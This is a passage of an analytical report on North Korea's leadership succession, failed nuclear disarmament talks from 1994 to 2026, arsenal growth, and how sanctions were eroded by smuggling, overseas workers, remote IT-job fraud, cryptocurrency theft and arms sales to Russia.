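| Military | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Cabinet | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Only the change for party officials was statistically significant. It did not appear when the researchers moved the dividing line to 2004, when Kim's grip on power was strongest, or to the first nuclear test in 2006. Of the 30 party officials Kim had clearly raised, 18 held important posts in his son's first two years in power, compared with only seven of the 41 he had not. Goldring argues in *The Kims Aren't Just Looking at Things* that promoting civilians also kept the army from vetoing the young leader's policies or turning him into a puppet.

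The shift toward the party looks real, but the 18 were probably not all outsiders. They include Kim Jong Il's sister and Kim Ki Nam, who had run the party's propaganda since 1992. Goldring and Ward caution that they cannot show that the promotions saved the regime. They point out elsewhere that very few non-monarchies have passed power from parent to child twice in a row. North Korea's case therefore has few others to compare it with.

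### Jang Song Thaek and Kim Jong Nam

Jang Song Thaek, who was married to Kim Jong Il's sister, was the most prominent of the officials Kim promoted. Kim had purged him in 2004 and sentenced him to hard labor, but by January 2006 Jang was back at Kim's side. After Kim's stroke, Jang became one of the most powerful men in the country, and outsiders expected him to guide his young nephew.

In December 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek arrested in the middle of a party meeting. State television showed the arrest the next day, and within a week a military tribunal had tried him and the state had executed him. These events are certain because the government publicized them. State media also announced that Jang had confessed to planning a coup, but no one can check this, and a confession to a North Korean tribunal is very weak evidence. Kim may have uncovered a real plot, or he may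 have wanted to get rid of a powerful relative.

Jang's killing fits a wider pattern that Goldring and Ward (2025) describe in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*. They argue that a new dictator first governs with the helpers chosen for him while he pushes aside his predecessor's inner circle, and later turns on the helpers too. Kim Jong Un purged the army chief Ri Yong Ho in July 2012 and had Jang killed 17 months later. In a 2015 report for the human rights group HRNK, Ken Gause wrote that Kim was dismantling a system of regents meant to ease him into power.

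Some accounts exaggerate the purges. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that six of the seven top officials who escorted Kim Jong Il's hearse had "vanished without a trace". But two of the seven still held senior party posts at the time. Kim Ki Nam kept his until 2017 and Choe Thae Bok kept his until 2016. Kim Jong Un was certainly harder on his inner circle than his father had been, and replaced people more often.

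Frequent purges can be a sign of fear or of confidence. Gause leaned toward fear, telling an audience in 2015 that Kim had not fully consolidated his power and that the next two to five years would be "critical for the regime", according to NK News. More than a decade later, Kim is still in charge. Purges carry a risk, since an official who expects to die anyway has nothing to lose by joining a plot. In the example above, his present life would be worth close to nothing, so he would be tempted by a plot with much lower odds of success. A ruler can reduce this danger by letting some disgraced officials return, as Jang did after his first purge, because the others then have a reason to wait.

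Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's older half-brother, held no post. He had lived in exile since 2001, when Japanese officials caught him at Tokyo's airport with a false passport and he said he was on his way to Disneyland. On February 13, 2017, two women smeared a liquid on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Malaysian investigators identified the liquid as VX, a nerve agent. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia that day. The women said they had thought it was a prank for a television show, and Malaysia released both in 2019.

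North Korea denies any part in the killing of Kim Jong Nam. The choice of weapon and the suspects' escape leave little doubt that its agents were responsible, but who gave the order, and why, can only be inferred. The most plausible motive comes from hereditary rule. If only a Kim can lead the country, an ambitious general needs another Kim to put in the leader's place, and so does any foreign government that wants a friendlier ruler. Kim Jong Nam was Kim Jong Il's eldest son and lived abroad, where such people could reach him, though there is no public evidence that he was plotting anything.

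### The next heir

Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, first appeared in state media at a missile launch in November 2022, when she was probably about ten. She has appeared often since, and doubts about her father's health have added to speculation that she will succeed him. 38 North's *Succession at the Crossroads* (2025) called it "entirely unclear" whether her appearances are the start of a succession. No earlier Kim had shown a child to the public at such a young age. Kim Jong Un reportedly also has a son.

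As they prepared for power, the last two heirs received military rank or party office as well as publicity, and the security services began to answer to them. If Goldring and Ward are right, a better sign than the daughter's appearances would be a group of lesser-known officials who suddenly start to accompany her father everywhere.

Kim Jong Un seems secure for now, but forecasts for his family's rule differ sharply. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw a "slow and irreversible breakdown of the Kim dynasty", although it also described Kim as firmly in control of the army and the security services. Young expects an orderly handover to another member of the family, partly because the party presents family rule as a source of stability. This is weak evidence, since the party would say so whether or not it were true. The two earlier successions are better evidence, but in both the heir was an adult,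 which may not be true next time.

If Kim Jong Un died in the next few years, his daughter would probably be too young to rule, and someone else would have to govern in her name. That person would remember that Kim had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, after Jang had helped him take power, and would have good reason not to hand over power when she grew up.

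## Negotiated disarmament from 1994 to 2026

Foreign governments that could not remove the Kims, or feared what would happen if they tried, bargained with them over nuclear weapons. None of the agreements required the rulers to step down or to treat their people better. Success would therefore have contained the country's most dangerous weapon and left the regime with more foreign aid and less to fear from abroad.

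A country can make a bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but inspectors can verify a freeze on plutonium much more easily than a freeze on uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor, and a second plant separates it from the spent fuel. A reactor is easy to see from space, and inspectors can count its fuel rods. Engineers enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades. The centrifuges fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

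### The freeze of 1994

North Korea promised not to build nuclear weapons when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985 (Albert and Maizland, *North Korean Nuclear Negotiations*). In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994, operators at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations.

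The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea would shut its small reactor and its plutonium plant and stop building two much larger reactors. In return, an international consortium would by 2003 supply two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea would also get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, North Korea had to comply fully with IAEA inspections only once a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, noted that the agreement put off dismantling the old facilities for at least five years.

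The freeze held. Inspectors living at Yongbyon confirmed that the reactor and the plutonium plant stayed shut, and American technicians helped seal the spent rods in canisters. The United States spent about $400 million on oil, though deliveries often came late. The promised reactors fell much further behind schedule. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) expected them to be completed well after 2010, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until that August. South Korea and Japan, which paid for most of the construction, spent more than $1 billion on the reactors, which were never completed.

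### How the freeze ended

Meanwhile, North Korea was trying to enrich uranium. Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf later wrote that A.Q. Khan, who ran a black market in nuclear technology, had sent the country nearly two dozen centrifuges. In October 2002 an American delegation led by James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about a uranium program. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, but North Korea later denied that they had made this admission.

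The consortium suspended oil shipments that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT. The freeze had kept the plutonium in the 8,000 rods out of bombs for eight years. By spring, North Korea claimed to have almost finished separating that plutonium, which was enough for five or six weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

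American intelligence estimated in 2002 that a uranium plant might be working by the middle of the decade. In 2007 officials admitted they were less certain how far the work had got. But the program was real, and in November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon.

### The Six-Party agreements

In August 2003 China began hosting talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. On September 19, 2005, the six governments issued a statement in which North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programs and return to the NPT. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The other five offered energy aid, and all six agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time".

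The parties had accepted that phrase without agreeing on the timing. The next day, North Korea announced that it expected the reactor before it disarmed. Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea, and Macau's authorities then froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea refused to continue the talks until it got the money back. On October 9, 2006, it tested a nuclear weapon for the first time.

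Negotiators tried again in February 2007 with smaller steps. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon for 50,000 tons of oil, then disable it and declare its nuclear programs in return for aid worth another 950,000 tons. It shut down the site that July and let IAEA inspectors return. American technicians oversaw the disabling work, and the State Department paid the North Korean government for the labor. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television and reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium.

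The five governments delivered aid worth about 745,000 of the million tons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Japan gave nothing, because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens it had abducted. The larger dispute was over verification. The United States wanted inspectors to take samples that could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had really made, but North Korea would not agree to this in writing. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and after the Security Council condemned the launch, it expelled the inspectors again. It tested a second weapon in May. Workers later undid the disablement, which had always been reversible, and restarted the reactor in 2013.

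### Sixteen days in 2012

The next deal was much smaller. On February 29, 2012, North Korea announced that it would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and would let inspectors monitor the site. The United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid, mostly products such as corn-soy blends that officials would find harder to divert from children and pregnant women. The two governments issued separate statements instead of signing a common text.

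On March 16 North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. American negotiators had reportedly warned that they would treat such a launch as a violation, because satellite rockets use the same technology as long-range missiles. North Korea went ahead with the launch on April 13, and the United States suspended the food aid before sending any. North Korea then dropped its own promises.

Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, put total American aid from 1995 to 2011 at about $1.3 billion. Nearly $600 million went to fuel and to disabling nuclear facilities, in exchange for limits on North Korea's nuclear program. Most of the rest was food. The fuel helped an economy severely short of energy, but the United States spent the $600 million over more than a decade, so it is unlikely to have kept the regime in power by itself.

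### Singapore and the trade refused at Hanoi

Until late 2017, Kim Jong Un tested weapons far more often than his father had. In April 2018 he announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and in May his government blew up tunnels at its test site with journalists but no inspectors present. On June 12 he met Donald Trump in Singapore, the first meeting between a North Korean leader and a sitting American president.

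Their statement was vaguer than the 2005 one. Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised security guarantees. They set no deadlines, defined none of the terms and arranged no verification. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, and North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War.

Kim and Trump met again in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019. On the second night, the North Korean foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, described Kim's offer. North Korea would permanently dismantle all the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, with American experts watching. In exchange, it wanted the Security Council to lift the parts of five sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy. It would keep its warheads, its missiles and any plants elsewhere.

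Ri called this partial relief, since the council had passed 11 resolutions. Trump said Kim wanted the sanctions lifted entirely. Both descriptions were defensible, because the five resolutions contained most of the restrictions that cost North Korea money. The United States proposed that North Korea give up all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in return for full relief. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser and an opponent of any partial deal, later wrote that Trump also asked Kim to settle for a smaller reduction in sanctions, and that Kim refused.

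Kim's offer would have closed the country's only source of plutonium and, by one estimate, a little over half of its known production of highly enriched uranium. Lair (2026), in *Keeping up with the Kangs*, estimates the annual output of each known enrichment hall. The halls built before the summit total 86 kilograms a year at Yongbyon and 73 at Kangson, a site near Pyongyang. Closing Yongbyon would have substantially limited the arsenal's growth, but it would not have removed any warheads. Trump turned the offer down, and the two sides have not come close to a deal since.

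### Why the weaker side will not disarm first

Two governments may be unable to make a deal even when it would leave both better off. If the deal weakens one of them, the other may later have both the power and the motive to break its promise, and no court can force a state to keep its word. The political scientist James Fearon described this *commitment problem* in a 1995 article on the causes of war. North Korea's weapons are its main means of punishing the United States for breaking a deal, so if it disarmed first, it would have to rely on American goodwill.

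Suppose Kim values keeping his weapons at 50 and the promised reward at 80. If he disarms and the Americans then break the deal, he may lose power and his life, which he counts as −100. He should accept only if he thinks the chance that they will keep it is at least 83%. Doubling the reward to 160 lowers this to 58%, so even a very generous offer requires a good deal of trust.

That trust is hard to earn because no American president can bind the next one or compel Congress to spend money. George W. Bush ended a deal that Bill Clinton had made. Five weeks before he met Kim in Singapore, Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama had negotiated with Iran.

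The United States has a milder version of the same problem. It cannot take back oil or food once delivered, and sanctions relief is hard to reverse because China or Russia could veto new Security Council resolutions. North Korea could meanwhile rebuild a plant or hide one. At Hanoi, each leader asked the other to give up some of the pressure that would enforce the deal.

Negotiators can reduce what each side risks by trading in small steps, as they did in 2007, or by using freezes. A freeze suited North Korea because it could restart Yongbyon if the oil stopped, as it did within weeks in 2002. Because North Korea could reverse the freeze, many officials in Washington thought they were giving continuing aid without solving the problem. Small steps also become harder when a state has only a few weapons left, because each one matters more to its safety.

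### Bad faith or a wasted freeze

Some analysts think North Korea never intended to disarm. According to an essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, North Korea negotiated whenever it feared attack. It signed the Agreed Framework after Washington considered a strike, joined the Six-Party Talks after the invasion of Iraq, and made the 2012 deal after Western air power helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. The essay argues that talking, or keeping to "a flimsy deal", made an attack less likely and gave North Korea time to build a deterrent.

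Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the Agreed Framework, interprets the same history differently in the book *Fallout* (2025). Wit said in an interview for *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate* (Kuhn, 2026) that Kim Jong Un's plan A was a deal with the United States and plan B was nuclear weapons. Wit thinks Washington relied too much on pressure and repeatedly underestimated how determined other countries are to protect what they see as their security.

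The timing of the talks does not show whether North Korea negotiated in good faith. A government that fears attack has reason to want both a security guarantee and a bomb, so it would negotiate after a threat whether or not it meant to keep its promises. The secret uranium program is better evidence of bad faith. Lair dates the completion of the main hall at Kangson to April 2003, so builders had probably started on it while the Agreed Framework was still in force. But a government that expected the Americans to break their promises might also have started a second program as insurance, and by 2002 the promised reactors were years late.

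Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who visited North Korea seven times, takes a middle position in *Hinge Points* (2023). He argues that the Kims pursued diplomacy and bombs at the same time, shifting the emphasis as circumstances changed. He says Washington had several chances to push them toward diplomacy and usually made the nuclear problem worse, beginning with the decisions of 2002. His explanation fits the record better than one based on a single fixed intention, partly because three different Kims made the choices. It is also harder to disprove, since a mixed strategy is compatible with almost anything North Korea did.

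Whatever the Kims intended, ending the freeze in 2002 looks like a mistake. The uranium plant was probably years from producing enough material for a bomb, while the rods at Yongbyon could provide plutonium for several bombs within months. The Bush administration could have kept supplying oil and demanded inspections of the uranium work separately. North Korea might have refused inspections and might have built a uranium bomb anyway, but it would have started with much less plutonium.

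The freeze also halted construction of the two larger reactors in 1994. The sites decayed, and North Korea never finished either reactor, even after the freeze ended. American analysts estimated that the completed reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, now estimates North Korea's entire plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms.

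Washington is less to blame for the collapse of the 2012 deal, because North Korea announced a satellite launch only 16 days after it, although a signed text that mentioned satellites might have prevented the dispute. Whether Washington should have accepted Kim's offer at Hanoi is harder to judge. Closing Yongbyon would have slowed the arsenal's growth, but Kim wanted the Americans to give up most of their economic pressure in return, which would have left them little to offer for the warheads later.

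### How the arsenal grew

North Korea conducted all six of its nuclear tests after the Agreed Framework collapsed. The missile ranges below are outside estimates, mostly calculated from test flights that went steeply upward to avoid passing over other countries. A heavy warhead would shorten these ranges. The warhead numbers from 2016 onward come from SIPRI. Its figures up to 2019 are rough guesses based largely on how much bomb material the country might have had, so they are not strictly comparable with those from 2023 on.

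| Date | State of negotiations | Nuclear tests | Longest-range military missile flown | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Agreed Framework signed | None | Hwasong-7, about 1,300 km | Plutonium for one or two at most |
| 2006 and 2009 | Six-Party Talks stall, then end | First (under 1 kiloton) and second (a few kilotons) | Hwasong-7, about 1,300 km | Plutonium for 6–8 |
| 2016 | No talks | Fourth and fifth (roughly 10 and 20 kilotons), after a third in February 2013 | Hwasong-10, about 3,000 km | About 10 |
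| 2017 | No talks | Sixth (well over 100 kilotons) | Hwasong-15, about 13,000 km | 10–20 |
| 2019 | Hanoi summit fails | None | Hwasong-15, about 13,000 km | 20–30 |
| January 2023 | No talks | None | Hwasong-17, about 15,000 km | 30 |
| January 2026 | No talks | None | Hwasong-19, about 15,000 km | 60 |

In *Nuclear forces, by state, January 2026*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 90. Only a few are likely to be thermonuclear, the much more powerful kind. They found no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. Wit thinks the missiles have at least some chance of hitting American cities, and an American president deciding whether to attack would probably have to assume the same.

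Since 2009, outsiders have had to estimate North Korea's nuclear material without inspectors. Independent estimates of its highly enriched uranium stock at the start of 2025 ranged from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, enough for 13 to 74 bombs if each takes 25 kilograms.

Production is also increasing. On Lair's figures, the plants finished before 2026 could make about 230 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for nine bombs. A new plant at Yongbyon, which Lair dates to June 2026, adds 85 kilograms and would raise the total to 12 or 13 bombs a year. The IAEA judged that the new building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The production figures are capacities, so actual output would be lower if machines broke down or uranium ran short.

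### November and December 2026

Kim still says he will talk to the United States, but only if it stops asking him to disarm. In September his sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the country's nuclear status "absolute" (Park, 2026, *Kim Yo Jong slams IAEA critics*). On November 18 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that North Korea had extended the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. Lair thinks the extension is probably for more centrifuges, because satellite images taken during construction showed an open floor without the small rooms that offices would need.

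Trump visited China that month for a regional summit and offered to meet Kim, who did not publicly reply. On November 25 Kim toured a weapons institute and two plants that make nuclear material, one newly opened and the other being expanded. He called the country's possession and improvement of nuclear weapons "an irreversible reality", according to the Associated Press' *Kim Jong Un vows to strengthen North Korea’s nuclear arsenal*. He also denied seeking recognition from other countries, according to Zwirko (2026), *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*. Some analysts had suggested that Washington could accept North Korea as a nuclear power in exchange for limits on its arsenal, so Kim's denial leaves Washington with less to offer.

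*What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) describes the tour as Kim's most significant inspection of warheads since 2023 and a possible signal of the kind of arms control talks he would accept. The Lowy Institute essay also favors an arms control deal, as the cheapest way to halt the program. Such a deal would probably resemble the 1994 freeze, except that North Korea would keep dozens of warheads and inspectors would have to check several uranium plants, including any that outsiders have not yet found.

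On December 3, Zwirko (2026) reported in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* that satellite images showed work had begun on a large new facility beside the main reactor at Yongbyon, the complex Kim offered to dismantle in 2019. The facility is probably part of his plan to produce more nuclear material.

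## Sanctions and the trade with China and Russia

At Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted the sanctions that hurt his civilian economy. The offer strongly suggests that the sanctions put pressure on him. By 2025, however, the economy was larger than in 2017, when the council imposed the harshest sanctions, and in 2026 Kim was building new plants at Yongbyon.

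The governments behind the sanctions wanted to keep weapons materials out of the country and to make the nuclear program so expensive that Kim would trade it away. Some also hoped that officials who lost money and imported luxuries would turn against him. The sanctions were most effective at raising costs, and did so for a few years.

### From weapons to wigs

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on North Korea* lists nine major sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2017. All nine passed unanimously, with the votes of China and Russia. The first, adopted on October 14, 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, banned sales to the country of heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful for nuclear weapons or missiles. A resolution in 2009 banned nearly all trade in arms, let governments inspect suspicious cargo and set up a panel of experts to look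 for violations. Two more in 2013 restricted banking and shipments of cash.

These early measures left most ordinary trade alone. In 2016 and 2017 the council began to ban it, one industry after another.

| Adopted | In response to | Main new limits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; no sales of aviation fuel to it; no new North Korean bank branches abroad |
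| November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | A yearly cap on coal exports; no exports of copper, nickel, silver, zinc or statues |
| August 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | No exports of coal, iron, lead or seafood; no additional workers abroad |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | No textile exports; refined fuel imports capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined fuel cut to 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil capped at 4 million; no imports of industrial machinery or vehicles; workers abroad to go home within two years |

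The December resolution also required governments to seize ships in their ports that had taken part in banned trade, according to the United Nations. But it did not stop shipments of crude oil, nearly all of which come from China.

The sanctions came too late to deny North Korea the materials for a bomb. By the time the UN Security Council passed the first resolution, the country had separated plutonium and probably had a uranium enrichment hall. Its arsenal has kept growing since. It might have grown faster if North Korea could have bought machine tools and electronics openly, but nobody can measure how much faster.

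### Exports, imports and growth

North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, so most outsiders rely on estimates from South Korea's central bank. According to the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019), South Korean agencies estimate how much the North produced of goods such as coal, grain and steel. The bank converts these quantities into GDP using South Korean prices and value-added ratios (the share of a product's price left after paying for materials and other inputs). The results show roughly whether output rose or fell, but the bank warns against comparing them with other countries' figures. Jones, in *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, adds that some specialists think the estimates are too optimistic.

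The trade figures come largely from other countries' reports and leave out smuggling and most weapons sales. The table uses the bank's yearly releases and, for recent years, figures from those releases as cited by Jones and in Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*.

| Year | Economic growth | Recorded exports | Recorded imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.9% | $2.82 billion | $3.71 billion |
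| 2017 | −3.5% | $1.77 billion | $3.78 billion |
| 2018 | −4.1% | $0.24 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 2019 | 0.4% | $0.28 billion | $2.97 billion |
| 2020 | −4.5% | $0.09 billion | $0.77 billion |
| 2021 | −0.1% | $0.08 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 2022 | −0.2% | $0.16 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 2023 | 3.1% | $0.33 billion | $2.44 billion |
| 2024 | 3.7% | $0.36 billion | $2.34 billion |
| 2025 | 3.5% | $0.47 billion | $2.66 billion |

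When the UN Security Council banned North Korean coal and seafood exports in August 2017, the United States said the ban would cost the country more than $1 billion a year, but some experts doubted this. Recorded exports fell by about $1.5 billion in 2018, partly because of the textile ban of September 2017, leaving them 91% lower than in 2016.

The economy shrank much less than its exports did. Its yearly growth rates compound to a fall of about 7% between 2016 and 2019. Sanctions did not cause all of that decline. The Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2017* (2018) records a drop in hydroelectric power in 2017, for example. But mining output fell by 11% that year and by almost 18% the next, as one would expect after the council stopped the coal trade.

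### The closed border did something different

The best test of what sanctions could do alone is 2019, when every UN ban was in force and North Korea had not yet closed its border against COVID-19. Exports stayed 90% below their 2016 level, but imports were only 20% lower and the economy had stopped shrinking. Sanctions had taken away most of the country's legal export income but had not caused a sustained economic decline.

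The border closure in 2020 mainly hit imports, which fell by 74% in one year, to $770 million. Exports were already so low that they had little further to fall. The Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2020* (2021) shows that parts of the economy that sanctions had barely affected also suffered. Transport and communications shrank by more than half, and shops, restaurants and hotels by nearly half. The economy lost about another 5% over three years. The difference between 2016 and 2021 is therefore partly due to Kim's own quarantine, not just to sanctions.

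Trade with China resumed in 2022, and the economy began growing again in 2023. Output has passed its 2017 level, according to a Bank of Korea official quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). But 2017 was already a bad year. On the same growth rates, output in 2025 was still about 2% below its 2016 level, so North Korea had lost roughly nine years of growth. Some of that growth would presumably have happened without sanctions.

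The recovery also did not enable ordinary people to afford more. Jones reports that the won fell from about 8,000 to the dollar at the end of the pandemic to more than 40,000 in August 2025. By one estimate, the price of rice rose from around 4,000 won a kilogram to 20,000. The World Food Programme estimated that 10.7 million people, 40% of the population, were undernourished. Sanctions are only one possible cause of this hardship, and the government's attack on private trade is another. But sanctions did hit industries where many ordinary people worked. Textile exports fell by 99.5% in 2018, and the garment factories had employed large numbers of women.

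In 2019 North Korea imported almost $2.7 billion more in goods than it exported, and in 2025 the gap was still about $2.2 billion. Few foreign banks would lend to it, so it must have had other income, much of it from activities the UN Security Council had banned.

### Fuel, coal and workers

The simplest way around the fuel cap is to transfer cargo at sea. A tanker loads refined fuel in an Asian port, with papers that list another destination. Its crew switches off the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position, meets a North Korean tanker in open water and pumps the fuel across, so no port official records a delivery to North Korea. The UN expert panel repeatedly reported that such deliveries had taken the country past its limit of 500,000 barrels.

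North Korean ships carry coal toward the Chinese coast and unload it onto barges, which bring it ashore. One government told the panel that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tons of coal in the first eight months of 2019, worth about $370 million. That sum is more than the country's total recorded exports for the whole year, so the fall in the table exaggerates the loss of income. But smugglers probably had to accept lower prices and pay for the extra handling, so the ban still cost the government money.

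North Korea also earns foreign currency by sending workers abroad. They log forests, build apartments and sew clothes, mainly in Russia and China, and the state keeps most of their wages. The UN Security Council's December 2017 resolution gave host countries two years to send them home. Some workers stayed, and others arrived later on student or tourist visas. In its last report, published in March 2024, the UN panel of experts cited an estimate that more than 100,000 were still working in about 40 countries.

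### Remote jobs and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korean programmers in China or Russia can work for companies in the United States without entering the country. A programmer steals or rents an American's identity and uses it to apply for a remote job. The employer posts a laptop to an American address, where a paid accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. To the company, the programmer seems to be working from an American home. The salary passes through the accomplice's accounts or through cryptocurrency before it reaches North Korea.

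In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for keeping such a "laptop farm" in her house. The scheme obtained jobs at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. The UN panel relayed estimates that North Korea's IT workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year in total. Some of these workers also steal data from their employers and threaten to publish it unless they are paid.

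AI has made these frauds easier. The workers use it to write résumés, alter photographs and prepare answers for interviews. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some workers using its model, Claude, seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it, yet they kept jobs at technology companies. Before AI, North Korea needed years to train each worker. The resulting shortage of trained people limited the scheme more reliably than any resolution did, and AI has eased that shortage.

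Hackers bring in more money than the programmers do. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest such theft up to that time. They had broken into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's software for approving transfers, and altered the software so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer while signing away control of the account. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. The thieves converted much of the cryptocurrency into bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses to make it harder to trace and freeze.

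Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is more than four times the country's recorded exports and nearly as large as its trade deficit. The similarity to the deficit is partly a coincidence, since launderers take a share and some of the money probably goes straight into weapons. Still, the size of the thefts shows how sanctions lost much of their force. The UN Security Council had banned coal and textile exports, which depend on ships, ports and buyers. North Korea can steal cryptocurrency without any of these, and governments can punish the theft only after they have traced the money.

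### Why the elite did not turn

Nobody outside the country has found good evidence that sanctions turned senior officials against Kim. Sanctions may have had the opposite effect. An official whose trading company can no longer export coal depends more on favors from the leader, and an imported car is a better reward when it is hard to get. Income from smuggling and hacking also tends to reach the state first, whereas a private garment trader might have kept some of her profits.

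The best evidence that sanctions influenced anyone is Kim's own behavior. He began his run of summits in March 2018, three months after the strictest resolution, and his main demand at Hanoi was relief from sanctions. He had other reasons to negotiate, including Trump's threats of war and the confidence he gained from having a missile that could reach the American mainland. But that demand suggests that the export bans gave Washington something to bargain with, as long as China and Russia continued to enforce them.

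### Russia closes the expert panel

The December 2017 resolution committed the Security Council to tighten the fuel limits if North Korea tested another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022. In May, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the limits, although both had voted for the 2017 resolution.

In 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the annual renewal of the expert panel's mandate, which it had always agreed to before. It wanted the council to put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves. The council postponed the vote from March 22 to allow more bargaining, but no revised text seems to have come of it, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On March 28 thirteen members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia voted against. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) called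 the veto the third step in an effort by Russia to undermine the sanctions.

The sanctions remained law, as Lederer (2024) pointed out, and the United States can veto any attempt to repeal them. But from the end of April 2024 the UN no longer had a panel of experts to investigate who was breaking them. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that the United States, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea accused Russia of closing the panel to hide its own purchases of North Korean arms. By then Russia was firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and any purchase of arms from North Korea broke resolutions Russia had voted for.

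In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team can publish intelligence from its members without Russia's consent. But it has no UN mandate, and it does not include China or Russia, the countries whose trade with North Korea matters most.

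### Shells and soldiers for Russia

In June 2024 Kim and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that commits each country to help the other if it is attacked. North Korea then sent around 15,000 combat troops to support Russia in its war against Ukraine. The new monitoring team's first report, in May 2025, said North Korea had also shipped Russia as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024.

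What Russia gave in return is less clear. Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025* lists money, food and energy. The monitoring team reported that Russia delivered more than a million barrels of refined fuel between March and October 2024, at least twice what the council allows from all countries in a year. It also reported that Russia delivered air defense equipment. Estimates of the total value are in the billions of dollars, but they depend on guesses about the price of a shell and how much Russia still owes.

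Jones notes that output in heavy industry and chemicals rose by 10.7% in 2024, the fastest rise since the Bank of Korea began its estimates in 1991, as factories made metal products for Russian weapons orders. The official export figures for 2025 evidently omit the arms sales, since they consist mainly of wigs, processed feathers and toys. Soldiers' and workers' earnings abroad do not count toward domestic output, but NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* reports that they helped to raise national income.

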